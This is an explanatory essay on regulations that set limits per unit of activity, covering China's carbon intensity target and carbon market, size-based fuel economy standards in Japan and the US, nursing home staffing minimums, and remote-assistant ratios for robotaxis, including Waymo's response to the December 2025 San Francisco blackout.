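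Chinese officials call their new policy "dual control" because it is supposed to limit both total emissions and intensity. The national climate plan of July 2026 repeats the commitment, according to Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030* (2026). But the government has not set a limit on total emissions. CREA's *Beyond the headline targets* (2026), published in September, finds no national cap or emissions budget in any of the new plans. China has promised that its carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030, without naming a year or a level. An absolute cap is to become the main target only after 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

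China has pledged to cut net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes this in Eco-Business' *Q&A* as a "big psychological jump" for China, whose earlier targets only slowed the growth of emissions. The 2035 limit depends on how high the peak is. If emissions are 100 units now and never rise, China has to cut them to between 90 and 93. If they first rise to 106, it only has to reach 95.4 to 98.6. Raising emissions before the peak therefore loosens the target, much as selling a lot of fuel in the base year would for a fuel company.

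China's CO2 emissions may already have peaked. Myllyvirta (2025), in *China's CO2 emissions have now been flat or falling for 18 months*, dates the start of the plateau to March 2024. The official figures for 2025 also imply a fall of about 0.25%, since GDP grew by 5% and carbon intensity fell by 5% (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975).

### A carbon market that expands with output

China's national carbon market opened in 2021 for power plants and added steel, cement and aluminum in 2025. Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026) reports that it now covers 3,680 companies and other large emitters, which produce about 8.3 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, more than 65 percent of the national total. Each emitter must hand in one allowance per ton it emits.

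The government gives companies free allowances in proportion to their output. Under the 2026 rules, companies with lower emissions per unit of product receive a larger surplus (刘, 2026, *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发*). The market covers only direct emissions, so an aluminum smelter doesn't need allowances for the electricity it buys.

Suppose the benchmark for coal power is 0.8 tons per megawatt-hour. An older plant emits 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour and a newer one emits 0.7, and each generates a million megawatt-hours. Together they receive 1.6 million allowances and emit 1.6 million tons, so the older plant buys 100,000 allowances from the newer one. If both double their output, they receive 3.2 million allowances and emit 3.2 million tons.

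Under a fixed cap, they would receive no more allowances for the extra power. The average price in 2025 was about 62 yuan a ton, or roughly $9. At 60 yuan, one more megawatt-hour would have these effects:

| Plant | Under the benchmark | Under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Older (0.9 tons) | Costs 6 yuan | Costs 54 yuan |
| Newer (0.7 tons) | Earns 6 yuan | Costs 42 yuan |

The price would probably differ between the two systems, so the table shows the incentive, not the likely outcome. The 48-yuan difference between the two columns is the same kind of output subsidy found in fuel standards, and it removes most of the older plant's reason to generate less. Under a cap, companies can also comply by cutting production, as S&P Global (2025) notes.

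The official goals for these industries are also ratios. The government wants emissions per unit of product in the market to fall by about 3 percent in the current plan period, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026). For electricity, it wants emissions per unit of power to fall by more than 10 percent by 2030. CREA points out that if generation grows by 5 percent a year for five years, the sector's emissions could rise by about 15 percent even with a 10 percent cut per unit (0.90 × 1.276 = 1.149).

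In August 2025 the Communist Party and the government published a timetable for changing the national carbon market. It is to cover all major industrial sectors by 2027 and to be essentially a cap-and-trade system by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline to advance low-carbon transition, strengthen national carbon trading market* (2025). Caixin's *China Unveils Key Upgrades for National Carbon Market* (2025) reports that some industries could have absolute caps as early as 2027. The government plans to start with industries whose emissions are already fairly stable, where a cap is easiest to introduce but probably has the least effect. The market does not yet include the chemical industry, which Myllyvirta finds drove more than half of the growth in fossil fuel use from 2020 to 2025. Adding chemicals and petrochemicals would bring coverage to about 80 percent of national carbon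 dioxide emissions.

### Why China chose a ratio

A cap is harder to set in a fast-growing economy because small errors in the growth forecast add up. Teng Fei of Tsinghua University explains in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action* that an extra percentage point of growth a year makes the economy about 5 percent larger after five years. In China that corresponds to 600 to 700 million tons of carbon dioxide. Rich countries usually grow by a steadier 2 to 3 percent a year, so their governments can set a cap with more confidence.

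A ratio is also the stricter limit when growth is slower than expected. Suppose China had expected 5 percent annual growth and set a cap for 2030 at 105.9, the level in the table. If the economy grew by only 3 percent a year, the cap would allow emissions of 105.9, but the intensity target would allow only 96.2. Dialogue Earth's article on the 2030 pledge warns for this reason that a loose absolute target could be a step back. Dual control would avoid the problem if China had to meet both limits, because the intensity target would be stricter if growth were slower than expected, and the cap would be stricter if it were faster.

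### Whether the target caused the growth in emissions

The national target mostly allowed emissions to grow rather than encouraging it. Governments have much stronger reasons than a carbon target to want GDP growth, and none of the evidence suggests that China expanded its economy in order to comply. From 2005 to 2020 the economy grew so fast that China could meet the target even if emissions rose by more than half. After 2020 emissions rose by 14 percent on the old accounting, more than twice the 6.6 percent the target allowed.

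Some of the detailed rules rewarded expansion. In 2024 the government excluded fossil fuels used as raw material from its separate target for energy use per unit of GDP, which Myllyvirta calls a major incentive to expand the chemical industry. Raw-material use grew from 7 percent of fossil fuel consumption in 2020 to 13 percent in 2025, though some of that growth must have come before the change. The carbon market also rewards efficient plants for producing more, but the payment in the example is small, at 6 yuan per megawatt-hour, and a plant also needs customers for the power.

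The government also dropped controls on energy consumption that had given local officials a strong reason to limit heavy industry. Dialogue Earth estimates that if China had met its target for energy use per unit of GDP, its carbon dioxide emissions would have peaked in 2021.

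## Fuel economy rules that loosen for larger vehicles

Just as China's intensity target allows more emissions as the economy grows, many fuel economy standards allow larger vehicles to burn more fuel per mile. An automaker can therefore comply by making a car more efficient or by making it bigger. Bigger cars usually burn more fuel and may be more dangerous to other people on the road.

Economists call this kind of rule an attribute-based standard. The regulator wants to change one characteristic of a product, here its fuel economy, but sets the requirement according to another, such as size. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, note that China, Europe, Japan and the United States, the four largest car markets, all had such fuel economy rules. Japan's targets depend on weight. US targets depend on footprint, the distance between the front and rear wheels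 multiplied by the distance between the left and right wheels. For 2012, the US target was about 36 miles per gallon for the smallest cars and 28 for the largest. In both countries, automakers have to meet the targets on average, not with every model.

### How a bigger car can pass

Suppose a rule lets a car with a footprint of 40 square feet use 3 gallons of fuel per 100 miles, plus 0.05 gallons for each additional square foot. A 40-square-foot car that uses 3.1 gallons fails. Its maker could comply by improving the engine or by enlarging the car. If each extra square foot increases fuel use by only 0.03 gallons, adding 5 square feet would raise the car's fuel use to 3.25 gallons, which is the limit for its new size.

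| Design | Footprint (square feet) | Gallons allowed per 100 miles | Gallons used per 100 miles | Gallons used in 150,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 40 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 4,650 |
| Better engine | 40 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4,500 |
| Bigger car | 45 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 4,875 |

The repair company did the same calculation when it took on more jobs to make up for the hazard of its depot. If each square foot added 0.06 gallons instead of 0.03, making the vehicle larger would never close the gap. But larger vehicles would still fare better than under a flat limit, because the rule would allow most of the extra fuel.

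To put this in general terms, let e be a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon, a its size, and T(a) the target, which falls as size rises. Let V(a, e) be what a buyer will pay for the car minus the cost of making it. The automaker maximizes V subject to e ≥ T(a). With λ again as the multiplier on the constraint, the two conditions are

∂V/∂e = −λ

∂V/∂a = λT′(a)

Without the rule, both derivatives would be zero. With it, the automaker raises fuel economy beyond what buyers would pay for, as if it received a subsidy of λ for each mile per gallon. Because T′(a) is negative, it also makes the car larger than buyers would pay for, as if it received a subsidy of −λT′(a) for each unit of size. The steeper the target curve, the larger the subsidy on size. A flat standard doesn't subsidize size, because T′(a) is zero.

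Whether or not they vary with vehicle size, these standards don't limit the number of vehicles or the miles people drive. Drivers of efficient cars pay less for fuel per mile and tend to drive more. Ito and Sallee add that heavier vehicles usually stay on the road longer, so the gap between heavy and light vehicles is wider in lifetime fuel use than in fuel use per mile.

### Clusters in the Japanese car market

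Japan's fuel economy target falls in steps as cars get heavier, so added weight lowers a car's target only if it moves the car into the next step. Under the standard in force until 2010, the target was 13 kilometers per liter for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car of exactly 1,520 kilograms. A few extra kilograms therefore let a car burn 24 percent more fuel per kilometer and still meet its target.

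The rule's weight thresholds make the response to it easy to detect. Buyers have no reason to prefer a car of 1,520 kilograms to one of 1,510, so without the rule the number of models should change smoothly with weight. Ito and Sallee examined every model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They found clusters at the thresholds, with more than twice as many models as at neighboring weights. When the government moved the thresholds to different weights in a new schedule in 2009, the clusters moved with them. A change in buyers' tastes is unlikely to have caused that shift.

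To measure the effect, Ito and Sallee fitted a smooth curve to the number of models at each weight, leaving out the thresholds, and adjusted it to keep the total number of models the same. At 1,520 kilograms, they counted 285 more models over 2001–2008 than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number. They assumed that the extra models would otherwise have been spread over the step just below, which implies that automakers had added an average of 110 kilograms, roughly a tenth of a car's weight, to about 10 percent of models. The true increase could be larger, because some models may have moved up by more than one step.

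Ito and Sallee also roughly estimated the additional deaths and their monetary cost. They used an earlier estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the probability that a vehicle is involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points. For 110 kilograms (242 pounds), the increase is about 0.02 points. Valuing a life at $9.3 million gives a cost of $2,026 per affected car. Japanese buyers bought about 5 million new cars a year, so if a tenth of them were affected, the cost was about $1 billion a year. They estimated 103 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars (their rounded inputs give 109), in a country with about 6,000 road deaths a year.

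The evidence that automakers added weight is much stronger than the estimate of deaths. The 10 percent is a share of models, not of sales, so the toll would be lower if the heavier models sold poorly. The calculation also doesn't subtract any lives that the extra weight saved inside the heavier cars.

### How weight moves risk to other people

Extra weight protects a car's occupants partly at the expense of people in the cars it hits. Suppose two cars of 1,100 kilograms each collide head-on at a combined speed of 100 kilometers per hour and lock together. Each car's speed changes by 50 kilometers per hour, and a more abrupt change is more dangerous to the people inside. If one car weighs 110 kilograms more, its speed changes by only 47.6 kilometers per hour, while the other car's changes by 52.4. The two changes still add up to 100, so the lighter car's change grows by as much as the heavier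 car's shrinks. If the second driver also buys a car that heavy, both changes return to 50 and neither driver is better off.

Buyers pay for the protection they get but not for most of the danger they impose on others. Ito and Sallee conclude that a regulator who accounted for this would tax vehicle weight, whereas Japan's standard subsidizes it.

Footprint has a more complicated effect than weight. An automaker can move the wheels farther apart without adding much weight if it uses lighter materials. According to Resources' *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review*, this was one argument for basing the US standard on footprint. Under a weight-based standard, a lighter car faces a stricter target, which reduces the benefit of making it lighter. Ito and Sallee cite a model by the economist Mark Jacobsen in which the US footprint standard has roughly no net effect on safety.

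### A simulation of the US standard

*Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) uses a model to predict how automakers would respond to the footprint standard. Competing companies in the model can change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology or give up some acceleration for better fuel economy. According to the news site Science & Enterprise, the model covered 473 vehicles in 21 scenarios, and automakers made their vehicles larger in 20 of them. The average vehicle sold in 2014 would be 1 to 16 square feet larger, which would reduce the expected improvement in fuel economy by 1 to 4 miles per gallon. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, reports the increase in size as 2 to 32 percent. In the University of Michigan's announcement, *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), Skerlos compares the lost savings to the effect of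 three to ten coal-fired power plants.

The incentive to enlarge vehicles was stronger for light trucks, which include pickups and most sport utility vehicles, than for cars. Whitefoot and Skerlos warn that this could make the roads more dangerous, since light trucks are already heavier than most of the cars they collide with. But they did not observe any crashes or redesigned vehicles. Their simulation shows that enlarging vehicles could be profitable under plausible assumptions, though its results vary too widely to give a good estimate of how much vehicles would actually grow.

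### Why regulators chose size-based rules

Until 2011, the US standard for cars was a flat 27.5 miles per gallon. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to weaken the current standards, explains why the agency gave up flat limits. In the program's early years, automakers had complied partly by making vehicles smaller and lighter, which put their occupants at greater risk in a crash. If the target is higher for smaller cars, shrinking a car does less to help an automaker comply, so the automaker has to rely more on better technology.

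A size-based rule also spreads the cost of compliance more evenly. Under a flat standard, a large sedan would need a much bigger improvement than a compact car, and the last mile per gallon would cost its maker much more. The same fuel could be saved for less money if the compact improved more and the sedan less. Size-based targets shift some of the improvement to the compact, but they lower the total cost only to the extent that size predicts cost.

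Trading can do this better. If companies can buy and sell credits under a flat standard, those that can save fuel cheaply do more of it, whatever size of car they make, and nobody has a reason to change a car's size to earn a looser target. Ito and Sallee simulated these policies for Japan, based on how automakers redesigned their models after 2009 to qualify for a new subsidy. The size-based standard distorted weight but was still more efficient than a flat standard without trading. Because it was an imperfect substitute for trading, they see less need for size-based targets in the United States, where companies could trade. NHTSA's 2025 proposal would end trading between companies from model year 2028, which would strengthen the case for such targets. The economist Ryan Kellogg has shown that uncertain demand can justify tying targets to size to some extent, though probably less than existing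 rules do.

Some critics suspect that the United States chose footprint to protect its own makers of large vehicles. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, rejects this in *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die*.

### Why American vehicles grew

US vehicles got larger under the new standard. Between 2011 and 2022, the average footprint grew by about 4 percent and cars fell from about 65 to 40 percent of total sales, according to Resources' *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production*. EPA estimated that the two changes together made average emissions per mile about 10 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

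The 4 percent is near the bottom of the range that Whitefoot and Skerlos predicted, and it includes growth that would have happened anyway. The US target is a smooth curve, so it has no thresholds where clusters of vehicles could reveal the rule's effect. Japan's experience is a reason not to attribute all of the growth to the rule. The average model in Ito and Sallee's data weighed 1,241 kilograms in 2001 and 1,477 in 2013, an increase of 236. Adding 110 kilograms to a tenth of the models raises the average by only 11. Even if the true effect was several times larger, most of the increase probably had other causes, such as demand for bigger cars.

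The evidence that US rules changed vehicles is better for the boundary between cars and light trucks. Light trucks have separate, looser targets, so the boundary works like one of Japan's thresholds. NHTSA reports that 68 percent of new vehicles now qualify as light trucks, although most of these can't realistically drive off road and are of little use for moving cargo. It believes automakers added features solely to meet the definition, and that the separate standards nearly eliminated the station wagon in favor of minivans and crossovers. NHTSA was arguing for weaker standards when it wrote this, and it did not separate the effect of the definition from buyers' preference for tall vehicles with all-wheel drive. Still, the looser target gave automakers a clear reason to sell a crossover instead of a wagon.

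### The US standards in 2026

NHTSA's final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed by its administrator on September 25, 2026, changes the standards for model years 2022 to 2031 and how the agency classifies vehicles. The agency expects the new standards to correspond to an average of 34.9 miles per gallon in 2031, down from 50.4 under the previous rules, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). These averages are forecasts because they depend on the mix of vehicles that automakers sell. NHTSA noted this in its proposal, which kept the footprint curves, so the required average falls if automakers sell larger vehicles.

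*Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* (Cuccio, 2026) reports that some light trucks may be counted as cars under the new classification. This would weaken the incentive to build crossovers as trucks, but it would also change the average fuel use of both classes even if the vehicles stayed the same. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of cars that use 2.5 gallons per 100 miles, crossovers that use 3.5 and pickups that use 5. If crossovers count as trucks, the cars average 2.5 and the trucks 4.25. If crossovers count as cars, the averages rise to 3 and 5, although the company's total fuel use is the same. NHTSA adjusted the proposed curves to allow for this.

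A coalition of 26 states, counties and cities sued on October 2, within a week of the announcement. The coalition argues that NHTSA's reading of the law leaves the program "toothless," according to *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). St. John (2026) reports in *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* that five environmental and consumer groups filed their own challenge the same day.

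The size of the fine may matter more than the level of the standard. An automaker won't spend more on compliance than it would lose by violating the rule, so the fine limits how large λ can be. NHTSA's analysis for the 2025 proposal set the fine at zero. Leaving aside credits and reputation, this makes λ zero too, so the standard gives automakers no reason to make their vehicles more efficient or larger.

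## Minimum staffing in nursing homes

Staffing rules for nursing homes require a minimum amount of nursing time per resident. They therefore set a minimum level of protection per unit of activity, whereas fuel economy rules limit the harm per unit. A home that doubles both its residents and its nurses still complies, although twice as many people can now fall or develop pressure ulcers there. But most of the evidence from US states is about homes that respond to the rules by changing the kinds of workers they employ.

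### Hours per resident day

The usual US measure of staffing is hours per resident day, the hours nursing staff work in a day divided by the number of residents. Registered nurses (RNs) plan and supervise care, licensed practical nurses give basic medical treatment, and aides help residents wash, dress and eat. The average home provided 3.76 hours in 2022, according to *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*. The lowest tenth of homes provided less than 2.79 and the highest tenth more than 4.88.

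The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates nursing homes that accept Medicare or Medicaid, the two big public insurance programs. Medicare mainly covers short stays after a hospital visit, and Medicaid covers long stays for people who can't pay. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024) set a national minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. Any nursing staff could supply the other 0.48. CMS repealed these minimums before homes had to meet them.

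For a home with 100 residents, 3.48 hours per resident means 348 staff hours a day, or an average of 14.5 people on duty around the clock. A home can meet that average with few staff at night. If 21 people work the 12 daytime hours and eight work the 12 nighttime hours, the total is still 348 hours, but each night worker looks after 12 or 13 residents. The federal minimum did not depend on how much care a home's residents needed, although CMS expected homes with sicker residents to exceed it.

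### Ways to reach the minimum

Suppose a home has 100 residents and 320 nursing hours a day, and has to reach a total of 3.48 hours per resident.

| What the home does | Residents | Nursing hours a day | Hours per resident day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 320 | 3.20 |
| Hires more staff | 100 | 348 | 3.48 |
| Admits fewer residents | 91 | 320 | 3.52 |
| Replaces some practical nurses with aides | 100 | 348 | 3.48 |
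| Hires more staff, then doubles in size | 200 | 696 | 3.48 |

The home can reach the minimum at no extra cost by changing its mix of staff. *Alleviating Worker Shortages Through Targeted Subsidies* (Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues, 2024) gives median hourly wages of $28.10 for practical nurses and $17.06 for aides. At those wages, the home could cut 44 hours of practical nurses' time a day, saving $1,236, and reach the minimum by adding 72 hours of aides' time for $1,228. The federal rule would have allowed this swap because it had no separate minimum for practical nurses.

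If a nursing home doubled in size and each resident's risk stayed the same, the expected number of falls there would double. But most of the new residents would have needed care anyway. If they came from a similar home, the total risk across the two homes would not change. Burning an extra gallon of fuel, by contrast, adds to total emissions. Admitting fewer residents can also move the risk to another home or to relatives who can't provide the care.

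### Why an extra resident makes compliance harder

The repair company could meet its limit by taking on more jobs. A nursing home can't meet a staffing minimum by taking in more residents, because each one raises the number of hours it must provide. Let N be the number of residents, H the nursing hours, w the hourly wage and s the required hours per resident. Let R(N, H) be the home's revenue minus all its costs except nursing wages. The home maximizes R(N, H) − wH subject to H ≥ sN. With the multiplier λ, the two conditions are

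∂R/∂H = w − λ

∂R/∂N = λs

The home hires as if it received a subsidy of λ for each nursing hour, and it admits residents as if it paid a charge of λs for each resident. A staffing minimum therefore allows a home to expand but doesn't reward it for doing so, whereas a fuel standard encourages growth because it works like a subsidy on output.

If a home receives the same daily payment however well it is staffed, an extra nursing hour brings in no revenue, so λ equals the wage. At an aide's wage, the charge for 3.48 hours is about $59 a day. Before a 2022 reform, Illinois paid homes an average base rate of $181.78 a day for each Medicaid resident, so adding a resident could still be profitable, depending on the home's other costs.

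λ is zero for a home that is already above the minimum. For example, a home with 400 nursing hours could go from 100 residents to 114 without hiring anyone and still meet the minimum.

### More aides and fewer nurses

A 1999 California law raised the state's minimum from 2.7 to 3.2 hours. *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) compared homes that started below the new minimum with homes that already met it. Aide hours rose by 10 percent on average and by up to 30 percent at some homes, but residents' health did not improve.

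*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2014) compared California and Ohio, which had both tightened their rules, with other states. Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5 percent. But the rules counted an aide's hour the same as a nurse's, and the share of professional nurses fell. Homes also cut staff who don't provide direct care, whose hours did not count toward the minimum. Despite these substitutions, care improved by some measures. Inspectors issued fewer severe citations, and some conditions that require intensive nursing improved.

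New Mexico and Vermont introduced their first minimums for total nursing hours per resident, 2.5 hours in 2000 and 3.0 hours in 2001 respectively. Bowblis and Ghattas (2016), in *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing, Quality*, followed 104 homes that stayed open. Compared with homes at or up to 10 percent above the new minimum, the 42 homes below it added 0.31 hours per resident, but the share of hours worked by RNs and practical nurses fell by 4.3 percentage points. The 41 homes more than 10 percent above the minimum cut 0.30 hours. If every home counts equally, the two changes in hours almost cancel, so the minimum narrowed the differences between homes but barely changed the average.

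Part of that pattern may be chance. Bowblis and Ghattas sorted the homes by their staffing in the two and a half years before the rules, and homes with unusually high or low staffing tend to drift back toward the average anyway. Puzzlingly, two of the four measures of residents' health improved at the homes that cut staff, and none changed significantly at the homes that added staff.

California raised its minimum again in 2018, to 3.5 hours, and added a separate 2.4-hour minimum for aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared the state with neighbors that had not changed their rules. Aide hours rose by 6.5 percent and total hours by 4.8 percent. In 2019, about 90 percent of homes met the total minimum, but only about 70 percent met the minimum for aides. Of 13 quality measures, one improved at the usual level of statistical significance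 and two more at a weaker level.

Paying homes for staff produced a similar shift. Since 2022, Illinois has paid homes a daily bonus for each Medicaid resident, which rises from $9 at 70 percent of a staffing target to $38.68 at 125 percent. The target depends on residents' needs, but the formula ignores staff qualifications. Gandhi and colleagues found that the typical home added 106 staff hours a week, mostly by hiring new aides. An earlier increase in Medicaid rates without any staffing condition had no such effect. Unlike a minimum, the bonus brings a home more money with each Medicaid resident it admits, as long as the home maintains its ratio.

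A 2022 Florida law changed which hours count toward the state's minimum of 3.6 hours of care per resident per day. It lowered the part that aides must provide from 2.5 hours to 2 and let other staff, such as feeding assistants, make up the difference. Peterson and Jester (2025), in *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes*, report that direct nursing care fell from 3.93 hours in April 2021 to 3.60 in October 2022, while hospitalizations and emergency visits increased. This is a before-and-after comparison during the pandemic, so the law may not explain all of these changes.

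### Who the residents are

Homes can also respond by admitting residents who pay better. *State Nursing Home Minimum Staff Mandates*, which Rachel Werner and three colleagues published in March 2026, covers nearly 6,900 homes from 2010 to 2023 in 22 states, 11 of which had no mandate. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the health policy institute Werner directs, mandates raised staffing without causing closures. A home's labor costs rose by about $273,000 a year, but its net patient revenue rose by about $546,000.

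Werner could not fully explain the extra revenue. Homes may have taken more Medicare patients, who bring in more money, or states may have raised Medicaid rates. Owners may also have stopped hiding some profits in payments to companies they controlled. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, points out that the study did not investigate whether homes cut housekeeping and kitchen staff or gave up Medicaid beds for short-term patients. It also notes that the added staff were mainly practical nurses and aides.

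Research on other labor rules suggests that staffing minimums could change a home's mix of residents, but the direction is unclear. *Worker earnings, service quality, and firm profitability* (Ruffini 2020) found that homes facing higher minimum wages recovered the whole cost by raising prices and attracting residents who could pay more. *Staff Level and Healthcare Access Equality in Long-Term Care Settings* (Dong) found a shift in the other direction under state laws against mandatory overtime for nurses. The share of Medicaid residents rose by about 1 percentage point, perhaps because Medicare patients arrive less predictably and need more overtime.

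### What holds back growth

The studies of staffing minimums document substitution among types of staff, but not growth in the number of residents. Bowblis and Ghattas used their figures for beds and occupancy only to adjust their other estimates. In those estimates, a rise of 10 percentage points in occupancy was associated with 0.14 fewer nursing hours per resident, so staffing didn't keep pace as homes filled up.

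A home can't add many residents without more licensed beds, and many states require an operator to prove that an area needs them. The average home in the New Mexico and Vermont study had 92 beds and was 89.5 percent full, so it had room for only about 12 percent more residents. Demand is also limited, because people tend to choose a home nearby, and occupancy fell during the pandemic. Workers are scarce too. Penn LDI reports that the number of nursing assistants fell by 20 percent between 2014 and 2024, to about 492,000. None of these limits comes from the staffing ratio, and they may be weaker in other industries that use one, such as driverless taxis.

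Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, studied a similar rule for hospitals, the minimum number of nurses per patient required by California's 1999 law. In general medical and surgical units that had been below the minimum, nursing time rose by 58 minutes per patient day, partly because hospitals hired younger and less qualified nurses. The hospitals also cut an average of 16 beds (14 percent) from these units and kept the remaining beds fuller. Heart attack patients went home 5 percent sooner and were no more likely to be readmitted, which Raja takes as a sign of better care. Hospitals had many empty beds to cut, so nursing homes with few empty beds might respond differently.

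AHCA/NCAL, the main nursing home trade association, warned in its *Staffing Mandate Analysis* that homes unable to find enough staff to meet the federal minimum might limit admissions, downsize or close, and that 290,000 residents were at risk of losing their places. Werner's finding on closures makes such closures less likely but doesn't rule them out, since the federal minimums for RNs and aides were higher than those in nearly all states.

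### The end of the federal minimum

CMS would have required the total of 3.48 hours from May 2026 and the separate minimums for RNs and aides from May 2027. Rural homes would have had until May 2027 and May 2029, respectively. In 2025, federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck down the rule, and Congress barred CMS from enforcing it until September 30, 2034. CMS then repealed it in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care* (2025), effective February 2, 2026, arguing that a single minimum ignored differences in residents' needs and in the local supply of workers, and could force rural and tribal homes to close. State minimums still apply. Bowblis and Brunt counted 39 states with staffing rules in 2021.

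In October 2026 the federal government and the states began a $275 million program to recruit and keep nurses in nursing homes, which repays up to $40,000 of each nurse's student loans (CMS 2026). Senate Democrats have proposed a bill to restore minimum staffing. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff 2026) cites a projection by Werner's team that the 2024 rule would have saved 13,000 lives a year. That figure may be too high, because residents' health improved little in several of the state studies.

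Federal law again requires "sufficient" staff without setting a number of hours per resident. It also requires every home, whatever its size, to have an RN on duty for at least eight consecutive hours a day. That comes to 0.16 hours per resident in a home with 50 residents and 0.04 in a home with 200. A growing home can therefore meet this requirement without adding RN time, whereas the 2024 minimum would have required another 0.55 RN hours a day for each new resident.

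## Remote staff per robotaxi

Robotaxi companies employ people who help driverless cars remotely. A Chinese guideline sets a minimum number of these workers per car, and the California Senate passed a bill that would have done the same. As with nursing homes, a company under such a rule can grow as long as it hires in proportion. But a robotaxi company can probably add cars more easily than a nursing home can add beds, and one event can leave hundreds of its cars needing help at once.

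### Assistance and remote driving

Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, calls its remote workers "remote assistants". According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. When it is unclear how a car should proceed, its software sends an assistant a question, such as whether it is safe to cross an intersection. The software can accept or reject the answer, and it does all the steering and braking.

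A remote driver steers and brakes the car in real time. Tesla's staff can do this at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Advice from remote staff can also be dangerous. The report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

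The number of remote staff a company needs depends on what they do. A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, and someone who monitors several cars has to divide their attention even when nothing goes wrong. Assistants who only answer questions can serve a large fleet if the questions are rare. In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of about 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The ratio is lower if only cars on the road are counted, but Waymo hasn't said how many cars are on the road. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't judge whether 70 assistants are enough even on a normal day.

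### China's trial guideline

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require automated buses, and taxis that are not fully autonomous, to carry a safety officer. Fully autonomous taxis may use remote safety officers instead, in designated areas and with the city government's approval. There must be at least one remote officer for every three vehicles. These officers must be able to take control of a car in an emergency, so their job is closer to remote driving than to what Waymo's assistants do.

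Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guideline, had found no final version by October 2025. Human Progress reports that the requirement has since loosened. The one-to-three ratio is therefore probably not a firm national requirement in 2026.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before crossing.

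Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to state regulators. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and had cars park or return to their depots.

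Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once, although several accounts mention about 1,500 stalled cars. The 1,593 stops also include some that had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, such as waits in heavy traffic. In more than 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's staff, tow truck drivers and first responders had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

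Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

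KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) covers a March 2026 city hearing on the blackout. Waymo's representatives said the company could add assistants when demand rose, but could not say how many people it had added for emergencies. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, later told KQED that Waymo's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

### Why the requests overwhelmed the staff

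The blackout caused a correlated failure, in which many cars fail at once from the same cause. Average request rates understate demand on such a day because cars normally run into trouble at different times and for different reasons. During the blackout, hundreds of cars with the same software faced the same problem within a few hours.

To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes an assistant two minutes. The cars then make 25 requests a minute, which keeps 50 assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants will usually stay between about 36 and 64, so a staff of 70 is almost always enough.

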